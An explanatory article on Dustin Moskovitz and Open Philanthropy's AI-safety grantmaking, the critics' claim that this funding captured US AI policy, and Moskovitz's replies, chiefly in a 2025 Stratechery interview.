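# Dustin Moskovitz's answers to the charge that Open Philanthropy captured AI policy

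## Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy and what it spent on AI

Dustin Moskovitz is an American entrepreneur who co-founded Facebook and later Asana, a work-management software company. He and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy funds global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and other causes, and since 2015 it has also funded work on the dangers of advanced AI. From 2023 to 2025, critics including the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt and the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the AI grants had built a network that steered regulation and public opinion, and Moskovitz answered them publicly.

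The dispute uses some loaded terms. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes risks from AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Critics use "doomer" to label people who warn of AI catastrophe. Regulatory capture, in the standard sense, means that an interest group gets a regulator to serve its own interests instead of the public's.

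Open Philanthropy acknowledges its connection to EA. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, described its founders and many early employees as sympathetic to the movement. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that the EA label now has "a lot of baggage" and that the organisation still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

### How the money moves

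Most of the money comes from the couple's Facebook fortune. Forbes valued Moskovitz's wealth at around $15 billion in a profile excerpted in Good Ventures' *In the News*. In 2011 he and Tuna launched their foundation, Good Ventures, which formed a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell. The partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017.

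Good Ventures has no employees. A program officer at Open Philanthropy, who is responsible for a field, investigates a possible grant and recommends it, and then a legal entity pays the grantee. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* states that the most common payer is the Good Ventures Foundation. Other grants come from donor-advised funds or from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a US 501(c)(4) non-profit, which can lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity.

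Moskovitz's formal role is that of a board member. The same page lists two boards, one for the company that employs the grantmaking staff and one for the research non-profit. Tuna chairs both, and Moskovitz and Berger are members of each. The title probably understates Moskovitz's influence, since he and Tuna supply most of the grant money and also cover the operating costs.

It is less clear how much the couple defer to the staff. In his Effective Altruism Forum thread, *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the AI governance and policy team, wrote that Good Ventures had decided not to fund some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. His team sends such opportunities to other donors. Another participant replied that Good Ventures had historically rejected almost none of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, but that trust had since weakened and staff had reason to keep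 their estimates in line with the couple's views. Muehlhauser disputed parts of this and said that his own staff often disagree about which grants to recommend. Both accounts suggest that the couple can rule out a whole category of grants without reading any applications.

Other donors now provide a larger share of the money. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put their share for 2024 at about 15 per cent. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he reported that they gave more than $200 million in 2025, out of a total above $1 billion. They matter especially in policy, where a group's backers affect who will listen to it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of right-of-center groups, which do better with identifiably right-of-center funders. Many of the top grantees also want no more than a minority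 of their budget to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

### Totals by year

Berger and Oehlsen say in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy began its AI work in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2016 the organisation estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. It had little idea what governments should do about it. As late as 2020 Muehlhauser was asking publicly whether tighter regulation would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. So the early money went to academic research, to institutes that could study policy, and to training.

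Open Philanthropy's early AI grants varied widely in size. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers whose first cohort had five fellows. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI, a grant that people worried about AI risk have argued over ever since.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, puts Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI at $330 million by 2023, citing Open Philanthropy. Wiki-style sites give $336 million for 2017 to 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* attributes that figure to an analysis on the forum LessWrong, which found that about $336 million of $2.8 billion in total giving, or 12 per cent, went to AI safety.

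That second figure, $336 million, is almost certainly too low for the period it is supposed to cover. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 alone. That would leave only $168 million for the previous seven years, about half of what Campos and Schiff report. The analyst may have stopped partway through 2024 or missed grants filed under another heading in the public database.

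Adding the organisation's own annual figures to the $330 million gives a better estimate of roughly $500 million by the end of 2024 and $850 million by the end of 2025. This is still rough, because the $330 million may only cover spending until partway through 2023, and the categories may not match exactly. Critics' totals of $500 million and $1 billion are nonetheless of the same order of magnitude.

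Open Philanthropy reported no exact total for its 2024 giving, so AI's share has to be estimated. Coefficient Giving (2025) put that year's money from other donors at over $100 million. If this was Berger's 15 per cent, the total was about $670 million. His letter implies a similar total, since it describes growth of over 50 per cent to more than $1 billion.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All giving | about $670 million (derived) | over $1 billion |
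| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million |
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million |
| AI total minus technical research | $122 million | $194 million |
| AI as a share of all giving | about 25% | up to 35% |

AI therefore received around a quarter of the money in 2024 and about a third in 2025. Both shares are well above the 12 per cent in the LessWrong analysis, which averages over years when the programme was much smaller. Global health remained the largest category.

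The AI budget has kept growing since the dispute. In March 2026 Berger still thought AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By the autumn Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. AI's share of its total giving is unclear. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Berger forecast $2 billion in total giving for 2026, with about half going to GiveWell's recommended charities. A billion for AI would leave nothing for animals, biosecurity or anything else. Either the total has grown since, or the AI figure counts multi-year commitments in full.

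### Research, policy and training

Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) divides the AI grants into technical safety research, governance and policy work, and "capacity building", which mostly means training people and helping them find jobs. The amount spent is clear only for technical safety research.

Technical research makes AI systems easier to test, understand and control. About $25 million of the 2024 money went to benchmarks for AI agents, some of which the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic use to check whether a model could help someone launch a cyberattack or create a pandemic. Berger first put the year's technical total at "roughly $50 million" and later at $46 million, while Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau* (2025), an event listing, gives $40 million. In hindsight, Berger thought this spending was too slow. In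 2025 the technical team published a detailed call for proposals and more than tripled its giving, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. Technical work rose from 27 per cent of the AI total to 45 per cent.

The critics care most about policy money, which none of these totals separates out. Open Philanthropy has supported AI work at think tanks such as RAND and the Center for New American Security, and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which compiles data on AI and semiconductors for policymakers. But the annual figures cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which may or may not include policy. They probably include some, because the same announcement lists among its successes a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and one of the two people who recommended it was Muehlhauser, the head of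 the policy team. If the totals include all policy grants, those grants came to at most $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025, and likely much less, because the same remainder also covered training. If the totals leave policy grants out, the published numbers give no upper limit on them.

Some training is also policy work. MATS prepares researchers, and BlueDot Impact, another grantee, has taught online AI safety courses to more than 4,500 people. But the Horizon Institute for Public Service places its fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks as technology policy staff. A grant for them could reasonably be classified as training or policy.

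The split is hard to settle from the public grants database, and even honest outside counts will disagree. Open Philanthropy lists $1.6 million for SeedAI under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but a similar sum for the London Initiative for Safe AI, a training centre, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A search by the first heading misses the second grant, while a search for "AI" picks up $563,000 for software that diagnoses rheumatic heart disease. The database also generally leaves out grants that other donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice, and the staff send right-of-center policy groups to those donors.

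### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Open Philanthropy argues that the field has too little money. In a 2025 appeal to other funders, it estimated that climate philanthropy came to $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what all philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 puts the AI total at $450–750 million. Open Philanthropy's $168 million was 22 to 37 per cent of that, and possibly more if the $168 million leaves out policy grants. Climate philanthropy was 54 to 89 times as large as Open Philanthropy's AI spending.

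The comparison fairly shows that AI safety is a small cause by the standards of large-scale philanthropy, although it sets one year's climate money against the next year's AI money. But it does little to answer a worry about concentration, because a funder that provides a quarter or a third of the money in a small field can have more influence there than a far richer donor has over climate work. Coefficient Giving more or less concedes this in the same appeal, where it describes the two organisations as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asks other funders to correct their blind spots.

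### The new name and the order of events

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to "Navigating Transformative AI", one of two renamings that autumn. According to the announcement, this was partly because some people had thought the organisation was against AI or technological progress in general. The grantmaking priorities did not change.

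The whole organisation became Coefficient Giving on 18 November, giving as its reason its growing work with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) is by its first director of communications, who joined in the summer of 2024 and made the organisation's public image an early priority. Sacks attacked Anthropic more than a year later, so his attack cannot have started the rethink, though earlier criticism may have played some part.

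The main dates of the dispute:

- **October 2023:** Politico reports on Open Philanthropy's money in Washington AI policy.
- **December 2023:** Weiss-Blatt publishes a tally of EA funding for work on AI risk.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill.
- **10 October 2025:** Moskovitz records the conversation published as Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*.
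- **Mid-October 2025:** Sacks attacks Anthropic, an AI company in which Moskovitz was an early investor; the date comes from Cryptopolitan's *Reid Hoffman defends Anthropic amid feud with David Sacks* (2025).
- **15 October 2025:** Open Philanthropy renames its AI programme.
- **18 November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.

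## The charge that his grants built a network to steer AI policy

The strongest form of the charge rests on Moskovitz's funding and investments, and requires no secret plot. Moskovitz and Tuna's money paid for AI staff in Senate offices, for think tanks that advised those offices, and for groups that warned the public about extinction. A senator who wanted a second opinion could easily end up asking another grantee. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, a company that some of the proposed rules might have helped.

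Critics made this case in pieces published between October 2023 and November 2025. They tend to treat three claims as one, namely that the money bought staff and expertise, that it bought laws, and that it bought public fear. The evidence for the claim about staff is much better than the evidence for the other two.

### The Horizon fellows

The charge reached a wide audience through Politico. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen Horizon fellows working on AI. It did so through the Horizon Institute, whose founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit pay people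 who work on Capitol Hill or in an agency.

A dozen people is a small number in Washington, but they sat in important places. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three lieutenants on AI legislation, and each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Bordelon asked the congressional offices what their fellows did:

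| Office | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich | The AI fellow always works under senior aides, and the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Mike Rounds | No reply |
| Sen. Todd Young | The fellow covers biosecurity and has limited involvement in AI |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan |
| House Science Committee | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
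| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and later joined the staff full-time |

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest. He told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that could benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the fellows came from.

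The possible gain came from Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana.

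Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, called it "misguided" to think that the organisation, its funders or its grantees were trying to make money. He said that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz had a financial interest in Anthropic and promised to put any returns into philanthropy.

Whether the companies stood to gain depends on how licensing would affect competition. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden those companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. He is probably right about start-ups that stay small, but one that tried to catch up would face the same rules with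 less money for lawyers and testing. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

Levine said Open Philanthropy had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon's founders were its consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said the programme pursues no particular policy goals, does not screen for belief in long-term AI risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. But Bordelon found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic ...", and also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This is weak evidence of a filter, although it would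 have told applicants what the funder cared about. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant.

Both men pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress. That is a fair answer to a general objection to outside salaries, but Stretton's objection was narrower. He worried about a funder with strong views on the subject the fellow handles.

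Several of Bordelon's sources were less concerned about the money than about which AI risks lawmakers would focus on. Raji thought a focus on extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest, so choosing the wrong topic could waste that opportunity.

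The charge soon grew stronger as others retold the story. Lazzaro (2023), summarising it in a Fortune newsletter, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, because Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Skaggs's complaint is more convincing. He said that a visitor to a Senate office would not have known who paid the fellow they were meeting.

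### RAND and Biden's executive order

RAND is a large research organisation that advises the US government. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for work on AI risk, and in May another $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, and in September 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

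That April, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. According to Bordelon, Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesperson, confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted discretion because the plan was unfinished. He also said that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

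President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. In December Bordelon published a second report, on RAND's part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. Cruz wrote that Politico had found that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

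RAND did not deny taking part. A spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes Hiday as saying that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. An AI researcher told Politico, in remarks that Liberty Nation reprinted, that RAND had gone too far by proposing key provisions instead of helping the administration draft its own, and had therefore become an "influence operation".

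Accounts conflict on whether Matheny himself helped draft the order. Best of AI, a news summary site, lists him with Alstott among the people involved in drafting it. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it.

RAND's influence on the order is well established, though its extent is disputed. Open Philanthropy's influence on RAND is harder to show. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House before the 2023 grants, so they already had contacts there. The grants may have paid for more staff and time without changing anyone's advice.

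Cruz's letter also overstates the case in places. It calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. It describes about $16 million in grants to RAND as money for AI risk, but Bordelon reported that almost two-thirds was for biosecurity.

### How Weiss-Blatt counted the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, wrote in Techdirt in December 2023 that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the field of "AI existential risk" since 2014. She based the figure on the funders' websites and two public collections of donation records, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. The rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs, from Sam Bankman-Fried's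 FTX Future Fund, and from the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective altruist fund.

She left out grants for work on jobs, fairness, privacy or disinformation, but counted everything else on advanced AI, whether the recipient was a university lab, a think tank or a campaign group. Her total therefore measures the size of a field, because she counted an engineer who tests models the same way as a lobbyist who wants to ban them.

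The total then grew quickly. A later count came to $883 million. In a post on X, which the link collection *Test Information Space* preserves, Weiss-Blatt explained that both counts had missed $665 million at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute had received a gift of Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency, from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, and had sold them. A year earlier she had credited Elon Musk with nearly 90 per cent of the institute's funds. By December 2024, in Techdirt's *2024*, her total was $1.6 billion. Her endnote gives the two largest parts, and subtraction gives the remainder:

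| Source of the money | Amount | Share of $1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (mainly Moskovitz and Tuna) | about $780 million | just under half |
| Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute | $665 million | about two-fifths |
| All others, including Tallinn and Bankman-Fried | about $155 million | about a tenth |

Weiss-Blatt named Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as the main donors, but by her own figures, Buterin's single gift was more than four times what Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and all the smaller donors gave together. Her figure for Buterin is the amount one non-profit received, while her figure for Open Philanthropy is the total of the grants it made. Without Buterin's gift, her total in late 2024 would have been about $935 million.

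The $780 million figure probably overstates AI spending. Weiss-Blatt added up the grants under three headings in Open Philanthropy's database: AI risk, "Global Catastrophic Risks", and capacity building for such risks. The last two include some AI training grants but also cover work on other catastrophes. Open Philanthropy had probably spent closer to $500 million on AI by then.

She calls the field "top-down" partly because so few donors fund so many organisations, and partly because of how she thinks EA recruits. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* she collected old forum posts in which members of the movement advised one another to discuss global poverty in public and introduce AI risk later. She also quoted the Centre for Effective Altruism, which in 2018 described its outreach as a funnel and wanted above all to bring a few people all the way through it. The posts are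 evidence that some members played down AI to newcomers, but weaker evidence that the focus on poverty was only a recruiting tactic, since global health is still the largest category of Open Philanthropy's giving.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, raised another objection in Fortune: the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map are "more fragmented and less sinister" than she suggests. Groups with the same funder do not necessarily share a plan, but they do have a reason to avoid positions the funder would dislike. Counting grants cannot show how often they do so.

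### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By June 2025 a White House official, David Sacks, was making the charge. Barack Obama had shared a New York Times article about AI and job losses that quoted a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks responded on X that Obama's post was "part of an influence operation" to further "Global AI Governance", which he called a power grab by bureaucrats and globalist institutions. He said the organisers were "Effective Altruist" billionaires with a history of funding left-wing causes. He allowed that concern about AI was reasonable in itself.

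On the *All-In* podcast, Sacks and his co-hosts extended this charge to Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. They accused EA of "astroturfing", which means passing off a paid campaign as a popular one, and pointed to Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials. They also claimed that before Trump's election the country had been on a path to global control of computing power, with only two or three companies allowed to build advanced AI. At the time, Republicans were trying to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and Amodei had publicly opposed that provision.

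Sacks returned to the subject in November with a post about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks drew on Weiss-Blatt's research, including her figure of more than $1 billion from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. That figure appears to be her earlier total, rounded down. Weiss-Blatt described Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. Sacks went further than she had, calling the funding "propaganda money" and blaming it for Americans' distrust of AI. He cited polls that compared Americans with people in China.

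An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that technology and science had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI had enormous potential as well as some unprecedented risks. The spokesperson said the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. The statement answers the accusation that Open Philanthropy is against technology, but does not address whether one funder has too much influence in the field.

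Sacks's version of the charge differs in substance from Politico's. Bordelon's critics thought the network distracted Congress from harms such as bias, and so protected AI companies from rules that would bind them now. Sacks thought it was producing too much regulation, and he counted worry about jobs as part of the campaign. Both sides feared that licensing would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. Otherwise, evidence for one version often counts against the other, so combining them overstates the case.

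In 2026, *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, raised the figure again. Most of its total comes from $37.8 billion in future giving that donors, including Anthropic's founders, have pledged.

### Staff, laws and public fear

On staff and expertise, the think tanks are stronger evidence for the charge than the Horizon fellows, because the sums were far larger. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. These grants made up almost all of CSET's funding. CSET told Bordelon that it kept full control of its research and recommendations. Another Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted an interviewee who called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Open Philanthropy has never hidden that it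 wanted to put more people with AI expertise into policy work. The dispute is over whether it chose people who already agreed with it, and how they affected the debate.

Ben Buchanan's career shows why the charge is hard to settle. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it each month, so a donor was not paying for a White House adviser. The Washington Examiner itself cautions that donors often back people who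 already share their views. Even then, donors decide through their funding which of the many people with views on AI get a career in policy.

To show that the money bought laws, critics would need to identify a rule that the government would not have adopted without it. The executive order comes closest, since RAND helped to write it. People inside the network have also claimed some success. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the chip export controls, the government AI safety institutes and the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. Critics can fairly quote this against anyone who says the network had no effect, but it is one participant's judgement, and it covers company safety policies and technical research as well as government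 rules.

Weiss-Blatt's legislative examples are weaker evidence against Moskovitz. In Techdirt she describes a proposal by the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, to ban open-source models above a level of training computation that Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. She also describes California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that EA-backed groups supported and the governor vetoed. The clearest success she cites is the inclusion of general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, which she credits to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. By her figures, that institute's fortune came from Buterin.

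The claim about public fear has a basis in Open Philanthropy's grants for media and advocacy. It gave about $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that Weiss-Blatt accuses of spreading AI doom to children. Together they received about 1.5 per cent of the $780 million she attributes to the organisation. Open Philanthropy is also the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, which places journalists through a fellowship, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It also provided over 90 per cent of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

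Other donors paid for some of the most deliberate messaging. Weiss-Blatt (2026) notes in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk.

Grants like these show that funders tried to change opinion, but not whether they succeeded. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Some of the most alarmed activists had no wealthy backers. In December 2025 Weiss-Blatt wrote that Stop AI, whose members had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, was a loose collection of volunteers without the funding she sees behind the rest of the field.

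## What Moskovitz said in reply

Moskovitz does not appear to have answered Sacks, Weiss-Blatt or Politico directly in public. Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine replied to Politico in 2023 instead, and a spokesperson for the organization replied to Sacks through Fortune (2025). Moskovitz does post publicly online. NDTV's *Facebook Co-Founder Says Tesla, SpaceX Are "Scams" Elon Musk Got Away With* reports one of his Threads posts, but it is about Musk, not AI grants.

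Moskovitz has discussed the substance of the charge with other people, most fully in an interview with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Before that, he argued with effective altruists on the EA Forum about the power of his money.

### The interview with Ben Thompson

Thompson recorded the interview on 10 October 2025. Sacks attacked Anthropic the following week, accusing its co-founder Jack Clark of hiding a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Moskovitz was responding only to Thompson, but the interview can look like a response to Sacks because Thompson delayed publication by more than a week, until after the attack.

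Near the end of a conversation mostly about Asana, Thompson, who described himself as fairly critical of EA but not as a safety sceptic, put a mild version of the charge. He thought the early safety proposals had ignored commercial competition. He also thought the Biden administration had believed too much of the safety rhetoric and, as a result, had damaged relations with China by using up a measure that would work only once. Using it then would have been a mistake if powerful AI was still 10, 20 or 30 years away. When Moskovitz objected that effective altruists disagree about these very questions, Thompson said Moskovitz was "enabling the whole lot of them" by giving them millions.

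Moskovitz replied that there is no EA organisation to give money to. In Stratechery he compared the idea to giving money to Antifa, the loose left-wing protest movement, and said that Open Philanthropy pays particular groups for particular work. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a headquarters issuing orders, but a weaker one to Thompson, because Open Philanthropy also pays for much of the movement's shared infrastructure, as Berger has acknowledged, and that money helps every faction. The critics also objected mainly to the source of the money, which is far more centralised than the movement.

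Effective altruists do disagree with one another about AI. Some want to pause its development, but Moskovitz called them a subgroup and said he was "not on that letter", probably meaning the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. He also distanced himself from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that advanced AI will kill everyone, saying that Yudkowsky makes "a lot of very confident statements". He added that anyone who reads the EA Forum can watch its members fight. These disagreements count against Sacks's picture of a coordinated operation, but most of the factions agree that AI could be catastrophic, which is the belief that critics say Moskovitz's money spreads.

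Moskovitz said Open Philanthropy itself had been "more measured" in its rhetoric, and its statements support him. Some of his grantees have been less restrained, such as the Center for AI Safety in its statement on extinction. If his defence is that he pays particular groups for particular work, then what those groups say in public is partly his concern.

Moskovitz said that most of what Open Philanthropy had tried on regulation had "gotten nowhere". Opponents of state AI laws often warn of a patchwork of conflicting rules, and he answered, "Can we have one first?" This is an odd defence for a philanthropist because it amounts to saying that much of the money failed. If true, it would mean he had not captured policy, although he could still be accused of trying to influence it.

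#### What he conceded about chips

Moskovitz made one exception, for chip export policy. He told Thompson that Open Philanthropy was "certainly" involved in it, and he accepted that people could legitimately disagree with the organization there. He did not say what the involvement was, and it could be anything from paying for research on semiconductors to pressing officials for a particular rule.

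Moskovitz defended limits on chip exports by pointing to how soon very powerful AI might arrive. The limits give the United States a temporary advantage but do lasting diplomatic damage. If the critical years come soon, the United States will have that advantage when it matters most. If they come in 2045, China will have had two decades to build its own chips, and the diplomatic damage will remain. Moskovitz said he did not know what would happen, but that early dates were likely enough to justify acting. Thompson expects a longer wait and admitted that he might be completely wrong.

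On chips, the two men disagreed mainly about a forecast, and neither needed to think the other was acting in bad faith. This part of the interview helps the critics most, because Moskovitz confirmed that his organisation contributed to a major national policy.

#### One AI or many

Moskovitz also raised a suspicion similar to the one Sacks and his co-hosts had aired on *All-In*, that effective altruists want the government to nationalise one AI and use it to suppress all the others. He had tried to find out where this idea came from. He did not think many effective altruists believed in it, and he "certainly" did not.

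Moskovitz expects several competing AIs, "if we survive", because he thinks no laboratory has much of a lead that rivals cannot copy. He also thinks much progress will come from the software built around a model, which can make a weaker model perform like a stronger one. But he allows that a company such as Anthropic might keep its next coding model for itself and use it to get ahead.

That answers the accusation about nationalisation but does not fully address the worry about licensing, because a person can expect competition and still support rules that reduce it. Deborah Raji's objection to licensing is about the effect of a rule, whatever its supporters want or expect.

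#### Sincerity and self-interest

Moskovitz also told Thompson that some of the rhetoric against AI safety surprised him, and that he could not tell whether the speakers, whom he did not name, believed it or were using it as a tactic. A week later Sacks made much the same accusation against Anthropic, but neither accusation shows whether AI is dangerous.

There is better evidence that Moskovitz's own concern is sincere. By his account he started out as a sceptic. He was investing in AI from 2012, through a company called Vicarious, and when effective altruists warned him about the risks, he thought they were science fiction. He assumed developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet and switch it off if something went wrong. Around the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, he still thought such models could not do mathematics and would never scale. He then wrote down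 testable assumptions, and events proved them wrong. He also watched companies connect their models to the internet immediately, and saw someone build ChaosGPT, a program whose stated goal was to destroy the world. This is his own recollection, but a person inventing a pretext for regulation would have little reason to include so many mistakes.

Thompson asked whether it was awkward to run Asana, which needed to adopt AI quickly, while being the best-known donor to AI safety. Moskovitz said the conflict was mostly superficial. He expects a serious accident and thinks the reaction to it would hurt both Asana and the AI laboratories, so he believes moving somewhat more slowly now would be faster in the long run. He was less comfortable about his ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, because even safety research can make models more capable. He called that tension "super real" and had not resolved it.

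Moskovitz answered the suggestion that effective altruists are naive about how the world works by citing his own experience as a businessman who attended Anthropic's board meetings and knew "all the players". He also called himself "a chair" of Open Philanthropy, although Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* lists him as a board member. His reply is a reasonable defence against the charge of naivety, but it does nothing to ease the worry about concentrated influence, because critics cite the same positions as evidence of that influence.

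Moskovitz also told Thompson that while he was running Asana, he sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers but lacked the time to argue his side properly. Thompson asked whether he had stepped down as chief executive partly to be more directly involved in the philanthropy, and Moskovitz agreed. His influence over the grants was therefore probably growing in 2025, as the criticism reached the White House.

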